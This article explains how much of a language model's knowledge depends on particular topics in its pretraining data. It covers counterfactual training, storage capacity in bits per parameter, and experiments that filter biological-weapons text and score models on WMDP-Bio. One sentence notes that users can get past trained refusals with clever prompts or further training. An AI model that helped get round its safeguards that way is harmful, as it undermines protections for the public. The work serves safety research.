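# How Much of a Language Model's Knowledge Depends on Particular Topics in Its Training Data

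## What it means for knowledge to depend on part of the training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of its knowledge about the world, such as the capital of France or the symptoms of measles, comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it is trained on a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Such a corpus is mostly web pages, along with books, scientific papers and program code. Developers decide what goes in, so they can leave a subject out. A model trained without medical text would presumably have less medical knowledge, but it is hard to predict how much less, because medical facts also appear in novels, news reports and biology textbooks. It is equally hard to predict whether the model would have less knowledge of biology.

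Developers who filter dangerous material out of training data want to know whether this removes the dangerous knowledge from the model, and what other knowledge it removes. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Some text could help a person with basic technical training to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) argues for removing it before training because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it. But *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons.

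### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modular TTT* (2026) describes a typical setup with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In this setup, all documents are joined end to end, then cut into stretches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Corpora are large even in research. One standard collection of English web text holds about 160 billion tokens from 365 million passages.

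The model is a network with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure does not mark which sentences are facts. It processes a line from a pharmacology textbook the same way as a line from a fairy tale, and the model learns the pharmacology only because it helps to predict the text that follows.

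Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens, in units called nats. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on it. A model that spreads the probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, which is roughly where an untrained network starts.

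### Why questioning one model does not settle it

A model's correct answer doesn't show which text the model learned it from, even if the answer appears in the training corpus. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that occasionally contained short scraps of French, often as quotations. Researchers could still get basic French out of the model, though anyone looking at the corpus document by document would have called it English.

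*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) estimated which training passages had pushed a model of 8 billion parameters towards its answers to factual prompts, such as the country in which a college lies. An ordinary keyword search was better than this method at finding passages that state the fact, but those passages were not necessarily the ones that most affected the answer. Many influential passages never stated the fact and instead made the model more likely to predict common names or the right kind of word. This mismatch was smaller in larger models with longer training, but it is still large enough that finding a fact in a training passage is a poor guide to how the model would answer without that passage.

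These methods estimate the effect of a passage from a single trained model. Checking the estimate requires retraining, which is usually too expensive at full scale. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which applies such estimates to examples that make models misbehave, acknowledges that an example's true effect cannot be measured without costly retraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) notes the same limit and describes the direct test as filtering out the documents, or adding them, during training.

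A model that answers questions on a topic wrongly, or refuses to answer them, may still have the relevant knowledge. Developers routinely train finished models to refuse certain questions, and users can often get past these refusals with clever prompts or a little further training.

### Training with and without

We can define dependence by comparing two models trained the same way, except that the unfiltered model trains on the full corpus and the filtered model trains on that corpus with the topic removed. The difference between their scores on the same test measures how much the unfiltered model's performance depends on the topic's text.

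Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, worked this out for single documents. For a document $x$ and a measure of performance $M$, they defined

$$\text{mem}(x) = \text{average } M \text{ on } x \text{ of models trained with } x \;-\; \text{average } M \text{ on } x \text{ of models trained without } x.$$

Their measure $M$ was the share of next tokens in the document that a model predicted correctly. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, so each document was in the training set of about 100 models and missing from about 300. They needed this many because training involves chance at several points, so even two runs on identical data differ, and this difference hides the effect of one document. The ranking of documents by dependence became reasonably stable only at around a hundred models.

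The subtraction isolates the effect of one part of the training data. Both groups of models train on the same kind of data, so whatever they learn about $x$ from the rest of the corpus cancels out. *TRAP* (2026) explains this in a study of how models memorize private text. The estimate from a single pair of models is correct on average but very noisy.

Removing a whole topic takes out thousands or millions of documents at once, and an effect of that size can be distinguished from noise with far fewer models. This helps because large models are expensive to train. Roland and colleagues trained three copies of each model below 2 billion parameters but only one copy of each at 2 billion and 5 billion, so small differences between the larger models may be noise.

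To isolate the factor under study, the experimenter keeps the network's design, the tokenizer, the training schedule and the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) the same across models, as *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) does. The quantity of text is harder to keep the same, because removing documents leaves less to train on. Chen and colleagues filtered a larger pool of documents until they had as many examples as in the unfiltered set. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their filtered models for slightly more than one full pass through the remaining text, to reach the same 550 billion tokens. In both cases other text replaces what was removed, so the experiment compares a topic's text with its replacement, and a filtered model may improve slightly on other topics because it trains more on them.

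When the filtered and unfiltered models differ only slightly, both may know the topic. Models can learn much of a skill without training on examples of it, as Marosi and Antal (2026) found for chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*.

### Three shares that are easy to confuse

People who ask how much of a model's knowledge "is" medicine may mean any of three quantities, which usually differ. The first is medicine's share of the training text, measured in tokens. The second is its share of the information stored in the model's parameters. The third is the share of performance the model loses when it is trained without medical text.

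In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, the fact that Paris is the capital of France appears in 5,000 documents, and the year a certain village mill was built appears in one. Measured by share of the text, the fact about Paris counts 5,000 times as much as the fact about the mill.

If the model has learned both facts, they take up about the same amount of storage. Picking one city out of about a thousand takes ten yes-or-no choices, or ten bits, and so does picking one year out of about a thousand. Repeating the fact about Paris makes it easier to learn but doesn't add any bits to it.

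Now suppose the developer removes every document about geography and local history. This removes 4,000 of the documents that mention Paris and the only one that mentions the mill. The filtered model can still name the capital of France, because a thousand football reports, novels and obituaries mention it in passing. It can no longer give the date of the mill, so the whole loss comes from the fact that had only one document.

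Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real news articles. Among some 38,000 articles with at least one near-copy in the corpus, the more copies an article had, the less difference it made whether a model had trained on that particular one, with a moderate correlation of −0.39. Rarity alone does not guarantee dependence. Some of the documents they examined were so garbled that even the models trained on them predicted them poorly, and leaving out such a document makes almost no difference. Similarly, if the model had never learned the date of the mill from its single mention, removing that mention would have changed nothing.

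### How to measure the difference

Loss on text about the topic is the most direct measure. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data, then measured loss on medical articles, biology papers (a neighboring science they meant to keep) and papers from unrelated fields. Loss works even for small models. They also tried question-and-answer tests on their smaller models, but even those trained on unfiltered data were too weak for the tests to reveal anything. However, loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a medical article are ordinary English. Roland and colleagues looked at the rise in loss token by token in a few sentences chosen as illustrations. It fell almost entirely on specialist words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, and barely affected the grammar around them, so a modest rise in average loss can hide a large rise on the words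 that carry the facts.

Multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring what people mean by knowledge. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of questions on 57 subjects, from law and philosophy to the sciences, and researchers often score parts of it separately. For example, O'Brien and colleagues use its high-school and college biology questions to test knowledge of an adjacent science, and 53 subjects outside biology to test everything else. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its four-option questions on areas such as dual-use virology and viral vectors, using facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need. A high score shows factual knowledge, which is not enough to make a weapon.

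A model that knows nothing about a subject scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. It can score higher if badly balanced options reveal the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they made a stricter 868-question version by dropping questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

They also used cloze scoring, which tests each answer separately. The experimenter adds each answer to the question, computes the probability the model gives it, corrects for length, and counts the most likely answer as the model's choice. This is harder because the model can't compare the options, and it rules out questions with options like "all of the above". Random guessing still gets about one in four questions right.

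Because guessing supplies part of every such score, a plain difference in accuracy understates what a filtered model has lost. The chance-corrected loss of knowledge allows for this:

$$\text{chance-corrected loss} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - \text{chance}}$$

"Before" is the unfiltered model's score and "after" is the filtered model's. Suppose they are 65% and 45% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%. The score falls by 20 points, but only 40 of the original 65 points were above chance, so the loss is 20/40, or 50%. The result is sensitive to the floor. If shortcuts in the wording let a model without the knowledge score 40%, the same two scores would mean a loss of 20/25, or 80%.

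The share of the above-chance score lost to filtering is also sensitive to noise when the unfiltered model is weak. Chen and colleagues report that scores on questions about dangerous weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. Each score is uncertain by 0.4 points either way. If those errors are independent, the 33% is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way.

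The compute ratio turns loss into an amount of training. Roland and colleagues record the unfiltered model's loss on a given kind of text about a hundred times during training and fit a smooth curve $L(s)$, the loss after $s$ steps. They then read the curve backwards, to find the step at which the unfiltered model had the loss that the filtered model ends with:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the filtered model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the unfiltered model})}$$

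Suppose the unfiltered model trains for 100,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.5 nats on virology text, while the filtered model ends at 2.7. If the unfiltered model reached 2.7 nats at step 40,000, the compute ratio is 40,000/100,000, or 0.4. Rathi and Radford use roughly the inverse of this ratio, which they call a slowdown. In this example, the slowdown would be 2.5-fold.

Converting loss to compute is useful because loss falls ever more slowly as training goes on, and at different rates for different texts. The fitted curve is a power law, in which loss is roughly proportional to $s^{-\alpha}$. A loss 5% above the unfiltered model's gives a compute ratio of 0.61 when $\alpha = 0.1$ but 0.38 when $\alpha = 0.05$, a difference that comparing the losses directly would miss.

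A compute ratio of 0.4 does not mean that the filtered model kept 40% of the facts. Early in training, loss on virology text falls mainly because the model is learning English and the style of scientific papers, which a filtered model can learn from other documents. Roland and colleagues suspect that this is why small filtered models keep fairly high ratios on topics they never trained on. A ratio near zero means that the filtered model predicts the topic's text about as badly as the unfiltered one did when its training had barely begun.

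## How much knowledge a model can store and what share a topic takes

Researchers count knowledge in bits to measure how much a model holds altogether and what fraction belongs to one topic. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one doesn't show either amount. The most exact measurements come from models trained on made-up facts, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge ordinary text such as Wikipedia contains.

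### Counting made-up facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) wrote a program that invents people. It gives each person a name and draws the other details at random from fixed lists, with 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study, 263 employers and two pronouns. That makes about 212 trillion combinations, so identifying one takes 47.6 bits. The program then writes the details as English sentences, using 50 templates for each kind of fact, so the same fact appears in many wordings.

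They trained networks similar to GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies and nothing else, then measured the loss only on the tokens that carry facts. In a sentence about where someone studied, the name of the university counts and the words around it don't. A model that knows nothing about a person's university spreads its probability evenly over the 300 options and earns no credit. If it gives the right university a probability of one half, it has one bit of uncertainty left out of 8.2, so it earns 7.2 bits. Adding up the credit for all the people and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio:

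$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{N\left(\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + \log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}\right)}{P}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ is the number of parameters, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details, 212 trillion. $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, which is included because the model also has to learn which names occur in the data. $p_1$ is the model's average loss on a name and $p_2$ is its average loss on a person's details, both in nats. A model that has learned a million biographies perfectly holds about 55 million bits, with 47.6 bits for each person's details and 7.3 for each name.

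Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times. At best, the models consistently stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter or slightly more, and none exceeded 2.3. When the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it, so the million biographies would fit in about 30 million parameters.

The models could also use most of what they had stored. After a little further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, with a modest drop in accuracy for models filled to their limit. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They extrapolate fourteenfold from their largest model, and the figure for Wikipedia and textbooks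 is a rough estimate.

### Why another method gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on data containing neither language nor real facts. Each training string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. One random string does not help a model predict another, so any improvement over guessing must come from storing the string itself. The researchers enlarged each model's dataset until the number of stored bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

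The two methods count different things. Every token in a random string is new information, so Morris and colleagues count everything the model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although the same parameters also have to store English grammar and the sentence templates. Their models must also connect each fact with many wordings, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, because capacity came out slightly lower when each person had one fixed biography. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that those models used some of their capacity to memorize the sentence structures.

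The 2-bit figure is more relevant for estimating knowledge that a model can use, but neither figure is fixed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to memorize random labels.

The limit also depends little on how many bits the computer uses to store each parameter. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a trained model's parameters to 8 bits barely reduced its capacity, though rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

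At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much, so the model cannot have stored most of the text word for word. When they repeated their experiment on web text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, the models retained less about individual passages and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation they offer is that a model at capacity can improve only by storing what many passages have in common. If so, much of a real model's capacity goes to patterns that belong to no particular topic.

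### Repetition, junk text and source labels

A fact takes many repetitions to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. The repetitions can come from different documents, since a single pass through a web corpus may include a well-known fact many thousands of times.

How much a model learns about a topic also depends on the rest of its training data. In another experiment, only one token in eight came from the biographies the model was meant to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, which stood in for junk found across the web, such as product serial numbers. Training ran eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored up to 20 times fewer bits of useful knowledge than it did with 100 repetitions and no junk. Against that same baseline,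 the shortfall was threefold with 300 repetitions and 1.3-fold with 1,000.

Filler that kept repeating the same 1,000 people did no harm. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article, the twentyfold shortfall shrank to twofold, and with 300 repetitions it disappeared. The token appeared with facts that were repeated, which was enough for training to favor them without any indication that the token marked useful text.

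### Which facts real models know

Researchers can test a commercial model's knowledge by asking it about obscure real facts, though they can't give it a known number of made-up facts and then inspect it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as what year a minor museum was founded. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six models of increasing size. A question went in the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it and the second did not.

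Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Most of the gain came from the middle tiers, because small models could already answer the easiest questions and almost no model could answer the most obscure ones. Scores on the third tier rose from near zero for models below a billion parameters to 97% for the largest. Part of this pattern comes from the method, since Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, but Li did not use most of the 93 models for the sorting.

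Li also used the relationship in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, which is much less reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that a scoring rule contradicted the description in Li's paper and that about 9% of the questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimates for the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper, which now gives ranges from about a third of each estimate to three times it. The method also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer when unsure, because it scores a refusal the same as ignorance.

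In all of their checks, however, newer models knew no more obscure facts than older models of the same size, even though the newer ones did much better on reasoning tests. This would be expected if the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, and better training methods mostly improve other skills.

The answers also show that models know some facts about a famous subject better than others. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. People often mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. Founding years were harder for towns than the towns' prominence would predict, and easier for journals. Li concludes that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the training text states that fact, although he could not count those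 statements directly and relied on stand-ins such as Wikipedia page views.

### Thresholds below which a model learns almost nothing

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the amount a model learns from a source can rise sharply, rather than gradually, once the source passes a threshold share of the training text. The researchers mixed invented biographies into educational web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training text, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, learned almost none when their share was 30% but reached 80% accuracy when it was 40%.

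Lack of space can't explain this. If each biography holds about as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's, then 320,000 of them hold 15 million bits, and the smaller model should have room for about 140 million. Longer training didn't help. Gu and colleagues continued training at a share of 20% until the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero, although 1,000 repetitions would have been plenty without the web text.

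Their explanation is that the biographies compete with the web text for the model's capacity. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so a bit of capacity goes where it lowers that average most. Storing one bit of a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to the fact's frequency $f$ in the training text. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it too, by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, the benefit of one more bit falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A fact is worth storing only when its frequency exceeds a threshold that falls at the same rate:

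$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely different frequencies. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and they measured 1.15, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They also found a similar relationship in three families of published models, though the rate differed between families. For those models, they used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common a fact is.

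The theory assumes that training always finds the best use of capacity, but real training does not always do so. The sudden jump also depends on all the biographies being equally common. A real subject has both well-known and obscure facts, so its facts would cross the threshold at different model sizes, and knowledge of the subject would grow more gradually.

### Estimating a topic's share

These results explain why a topic's share of the tokens is a poor guide to its share of the stored bits. For one version of their data, Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 biographies for each of a million people. The text came to 22 gigabytes, but the details it was meant to convey amount to about 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes. Most of the text is repetition and ordinary English. A topic can also have a great deal of text in which each fact appears only once or twice, and the model may store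 almost none of those facts.

A better estimate starts with the number of facts the model has learned. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters that stores 2 bits in each would hold 14 billion bits. If it has learned one million facts about a topic and each fact takes 50 bits, the topic occupies 50 million bits, or about 0.36% of the total. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Bits for the topic | Capacity of the model | Topic's share |
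|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 million | 14 billion | 0.36% |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 50 million | 25.2 billion | 0.20% |
| 1 bit per parameter | 50 million | 7 billion | 0.71% |
| 10 bits per fact | 10 million | 14 billion | 0.07% |
| 10 million facts | 500 million | 14 billion | 3.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 50 million | 2 billion | 2.5% |

The topic's share of what a model can store ranges from less than a tenth of a percent to a few percent. The number of facts and the bits per fact are the hardest quantities to estimate. Fifty bits is a high estimate for a single fact. It is slightly more than all the details of one invented person take, while Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits once a model knows the likely range of dates. If only a fifth of the million facts are common enough for a model to learn, the topic's share in the starting case also drops to 0.07%.

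The calculation treats medical knowledge as a list of separate facts, which leaves out how drugs and diseases relate to each other. Many facts also belong to several topics. The structure of a virus, for example, is part of both medicine and biology, so adding up the shares of all topics would count some bits more than once. The estimate also divides by the amount the model could store. If the model is only half full, the topic's share of the knowledge it has stored is twice as large as the estimate.

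No study appears to have measured stored bits by topic in a model trained on ordinary text. Li's results come closest, since they include separate scores for different fields. For example, models recognized 44% of the researchers in programming languages but only 18% of those in computer architecture. However, these are percentages of correct answers on a small sample of questions. Converting them to bits would require knowing how many facts each field contains and how hard each one is to guess.

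### Whether removing a topic makes room for other knowledge

Removing a topic frees no useful room in a model that has spare capacity. If the model is full, the theory of Gu and colleagues implies that the freed capacity would go to whatever lowers the loss most on the remaining text. The benefit would usually be small. In the starting case above, removing the topic is like making the model 0.36% larger. Gu and colleagues measured how loss on web text falls as model size increases. At that rate, the part of the loss that a larger model could still remove would fall by about 0.1%.

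It is hard to tell whether a particular model is full. *Capacity Matters* (2025) trained a small transformer on 50,000 facts, and it learned about 46,800 of them. Given 100,000 facts, it learned about 86,800, so it must have had room for the 3,200 it missed from the smaller set. The paper gives no clear reason why it missed them. According to earlier work described in *Position* (2026), models memorize most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that.

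Removing a topic frees training tokens as well as storage in the parameters, and the freed tokens may matter more. Suppose the topic made up 5% of the tokens, and the developer replaces it with more of the same mixture of other text. Every remaining fact then appears about 5% more often. By the measured threshold rule, this helps with rare facts about as much as making the model 4.5% larger, whereas freeing the topic's storage was equivalent to making it only 0.36% larger.

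Both sets of experiments with invented biographies suggest that some text can reduce what a model learns from other text without taking up much storage. In the junk experiment, most of the 100 million other people appeared less than once on average during training, so the model could have stored very little about them, yet it learned far fewer of the useful facts. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that was 30% biographies. The model learned almost none of them, but its predictions of web text still became noticeably worse, probably because it had trained on less web text.

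They also showed that removing text can increase how much a model learns. With all 1.28 million biographies in the mixture, the model learned almost none. When they kept a random quarter and repeated it more often, the model answered 24% of the questions about the full set correctly, which means it had learned nearly everything in that quarter. Keeping 56% raised the score to 40%, but when they kept 62.5%, each biography again appeared too rarely to be learned, and the score fell to near zero.

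These experiments suggest that the effect of removing a topic would depend on the kind of text removed. Repeating a few facts many times did not harm a model's other knowledge as long as the other facts still appeared just as often, but adding many rarely repeated details harmed it a great deal. Removing a topic full of such details should therefore help the rest of the model's knowledge more than removing the same amount of text about a few familiar facts. None of the experiments tested this directly by removing a real subject from a large corpus and counting the facts that a model learned in its place.

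## How much of a topic is lost when its documents are removed

To measure how much a model depends on a real topic, researchers have to remove that topic from a real corpus. The most direct way is document filtering, which removes every document that a keyword list or a classifier assigns to the topic. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on the biology of dangerous pathogens, and their models lost between 28% and all of their above-chance score on the topic, depending on the filter and the test. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their model lost a third of its above-chance score on that topic.

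### How document filtering works

The developer first has to define the topic, usually by collecting examples of text to remove and of similar text to keep. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that the creators of the WMDP-Bio test had already sorted into 24,453 on subjects close to biological weapons, including those behind the test questions, and 66,360 on general biology.

Next, the researchers built a keyword list. They had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 of the weapons-related papers, then check whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. They dropped those that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some, such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), are specific to dangerous pathogens. Others, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", are common in ordinary science. A program flags any document that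 contains at least two of the terms. Searching for words takes so little computation that it can cover hundreds of millions of documents, and about 92% of them pass without further checks.

A smaller language model, trained as a classifier, can then estimate the probability that each flagged document belongs to the topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labeled documents. Nearly all the examples labeled by experts were scientific papers, but web pages can state the same facts in other forms, so the team had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier scored long documents in chunks, and the filter removed a document if any chunk scored above a chosen threshold.

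Finally, the developer refills the corpus to its original length and trains a model on it from scratch. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### Why a thorough filter removes harmless text

Precision is the share of removed documents that really belong to the topic. Recall is the share of the topic's documents that the filter removes. A filter meant to remove all of a topic's documents needs high recall, and when the topic is rare, high recall usually means low precision.

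Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million are about the topic. A filter that flags 98% of them and 8% of everything else removes 9,800 documents on the topic along with 79,200 others, so its precision is 11%. With a higher threshold, it might flag 80% of the topic's documents and only 0.5% of everything else. It would then remove 4,950 unrelated documents but leave 2,000 on the topic. A fact that appeared in 1,000 of the original documents would still appear in about 200, which may be enough for the model to learn it.

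O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had a recall of 98%, with a precision of 58% on documents drawn from the WMDP collections and 44% once they added ordinary web pages. Precision on the full corpus was probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents belonged to the topic, a far larger share than on the web. Used alone, the keyword list removed 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million. When a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 checked the flagged documents, the filter removed only 0.94%. If 0.94% is close to the topic's true share, only about one in nine documents removed by the keyword list was about the topic.

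A document about one subject can mention another. Rathi and Radford point out that models can learn from short passages within a document, and that a document filter has to discard a lot of harmless text to remove them. Their alternative, token filtering, removes only the relevant tokens.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in how their training data was filtered. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture in a stage called annealing. Half of the annealing text was web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, and questions with answers.

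The strong filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same during pretraining, but during annealing it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, so it removed only 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep about the same amount of science in the mixture.

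They also tried the classifier in both stages, only in pretraining, and in both stages with the much higher threshold of 0.5 (the extra-weak filter). EleutherAI, the research group that released the models, lists the scores for every version on its *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page. All scores in the table are percentages, and the multiple-choice column uses the stricter set of 868 WMDP-Bio questions.

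| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
| Classifier in pretraining only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |
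| Extra-weak filter | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 18.0 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The strong filter removed 7.6 of those points (42%), and the weak filter removed 9.0 (50%). On the cloze test, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 11.3 points above chance. The weak filter removed 84% of that margin, and the strong filter removed 105%, which put the score slightly below chance, so the test could no longer detect any knowledge of the topic.

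Most of the differences between the filters are too small to interpret. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has a sampling error of about 1.7 points either way, which makes the 42% uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. Scores for the same model on the same questions also differ by up to 0.7 points between the paper's tables. Each row describes a single trained model.

Scores on the general tests changed much less. PIQA covers everyday physical situations, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. Neither the strong nor the weak filter changed either score by as much as a point. On MMLU, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points, or 9% of the unfiltered model's score above chance, while the weak filter lowered it by only 0.1 points.

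LAMBADA measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage when a reader would need the whole passage to guess it. The score rose by 7 points with the weak filter, but it also changes a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model scored 63% before annealing and 47% after it.

A drop in biology scores alone would barely change the overall MMLU score. O'Brien and colleagues report a separate score for high-school and college biology, but only as a bar in a chart with no printed value. They describe the effects of filtering on general capabilities as minor.

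### Which documents the knowledge came from

When the extra-weak filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, the model lost 61% of its above-chance score on the cloze test and 28% on the multiple-choice test. The strong filter removed nine times as many pretraining documents, but the model did not lose nine times as much.

The rest disappeared only when the filter also removed documents that the classifier had rated as more likely harmless than not. Some of these were probably on the topic but misclassified. Others may have been ordinary biology or medicine texts that happened to include a relevant fact.

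The useful text is also concentrated within documents. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software tool for tracing a model's behavior back to its training data. In one test of the tool, researchers further trained the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from weapons-related papers. They estimated how much each token helped with the stricter WMDP-Bio questions, removed the most helpful 10%, and repeated the training. Removing these tokens raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The first increase is about 21 times the second, but the ratio would probably be smaller on other questions about the same topic, because the researchers chose the tokens for their effect on these questions.

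O'Brien and colleagues also trained the weakly filtered model further on either 150 million tokens of the weapons-related papers or 150 million tokens from the annealing documents that the classifier had scored highest. The papers raised the WMDP-Bio scores more, especially on the cloze test. This is partly because WMDP-Bio's creators drew their questions from those papers. But even a document that the classifier is confident about may contain few of the facts being tested, so the share of the corpus that a filter removes is a poor guide to how much knowledge the model will lose.

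### Why the result depends on the test

Always choosing the longest answer on the original WMDP-Bio test gives a score of 46%, higher than either the strongly or the weakly filtered model scored. A score in the low forties on that version therefore doesn't prove that a model knows any virology.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for questions with shortcuts by giving three models only the answer options. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the stricter set leaves these out. One of the omitted questions asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate, and its correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four.

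The table gives the scores and chance-corrected loss for each version of the test. The figures for the 868 questions come from another of the paper's tables and differ slightly from those above, so the loss from the strong filter is 47% here instead of 42%.

| Version of WMDP-Bio | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Loss, strong filter | Loss, weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79 | 39.91 | 41.16 | 46% | 42% |
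| 405 questions with shortcuts | 73.33 | 49.14 | 56.79 | 50% | 34% |
| 868 remaining questions | 43.20 | 34.68 | 33.87 | 47% | 51% |
| 1,076 questions, cloze | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 | 105% | 84% |

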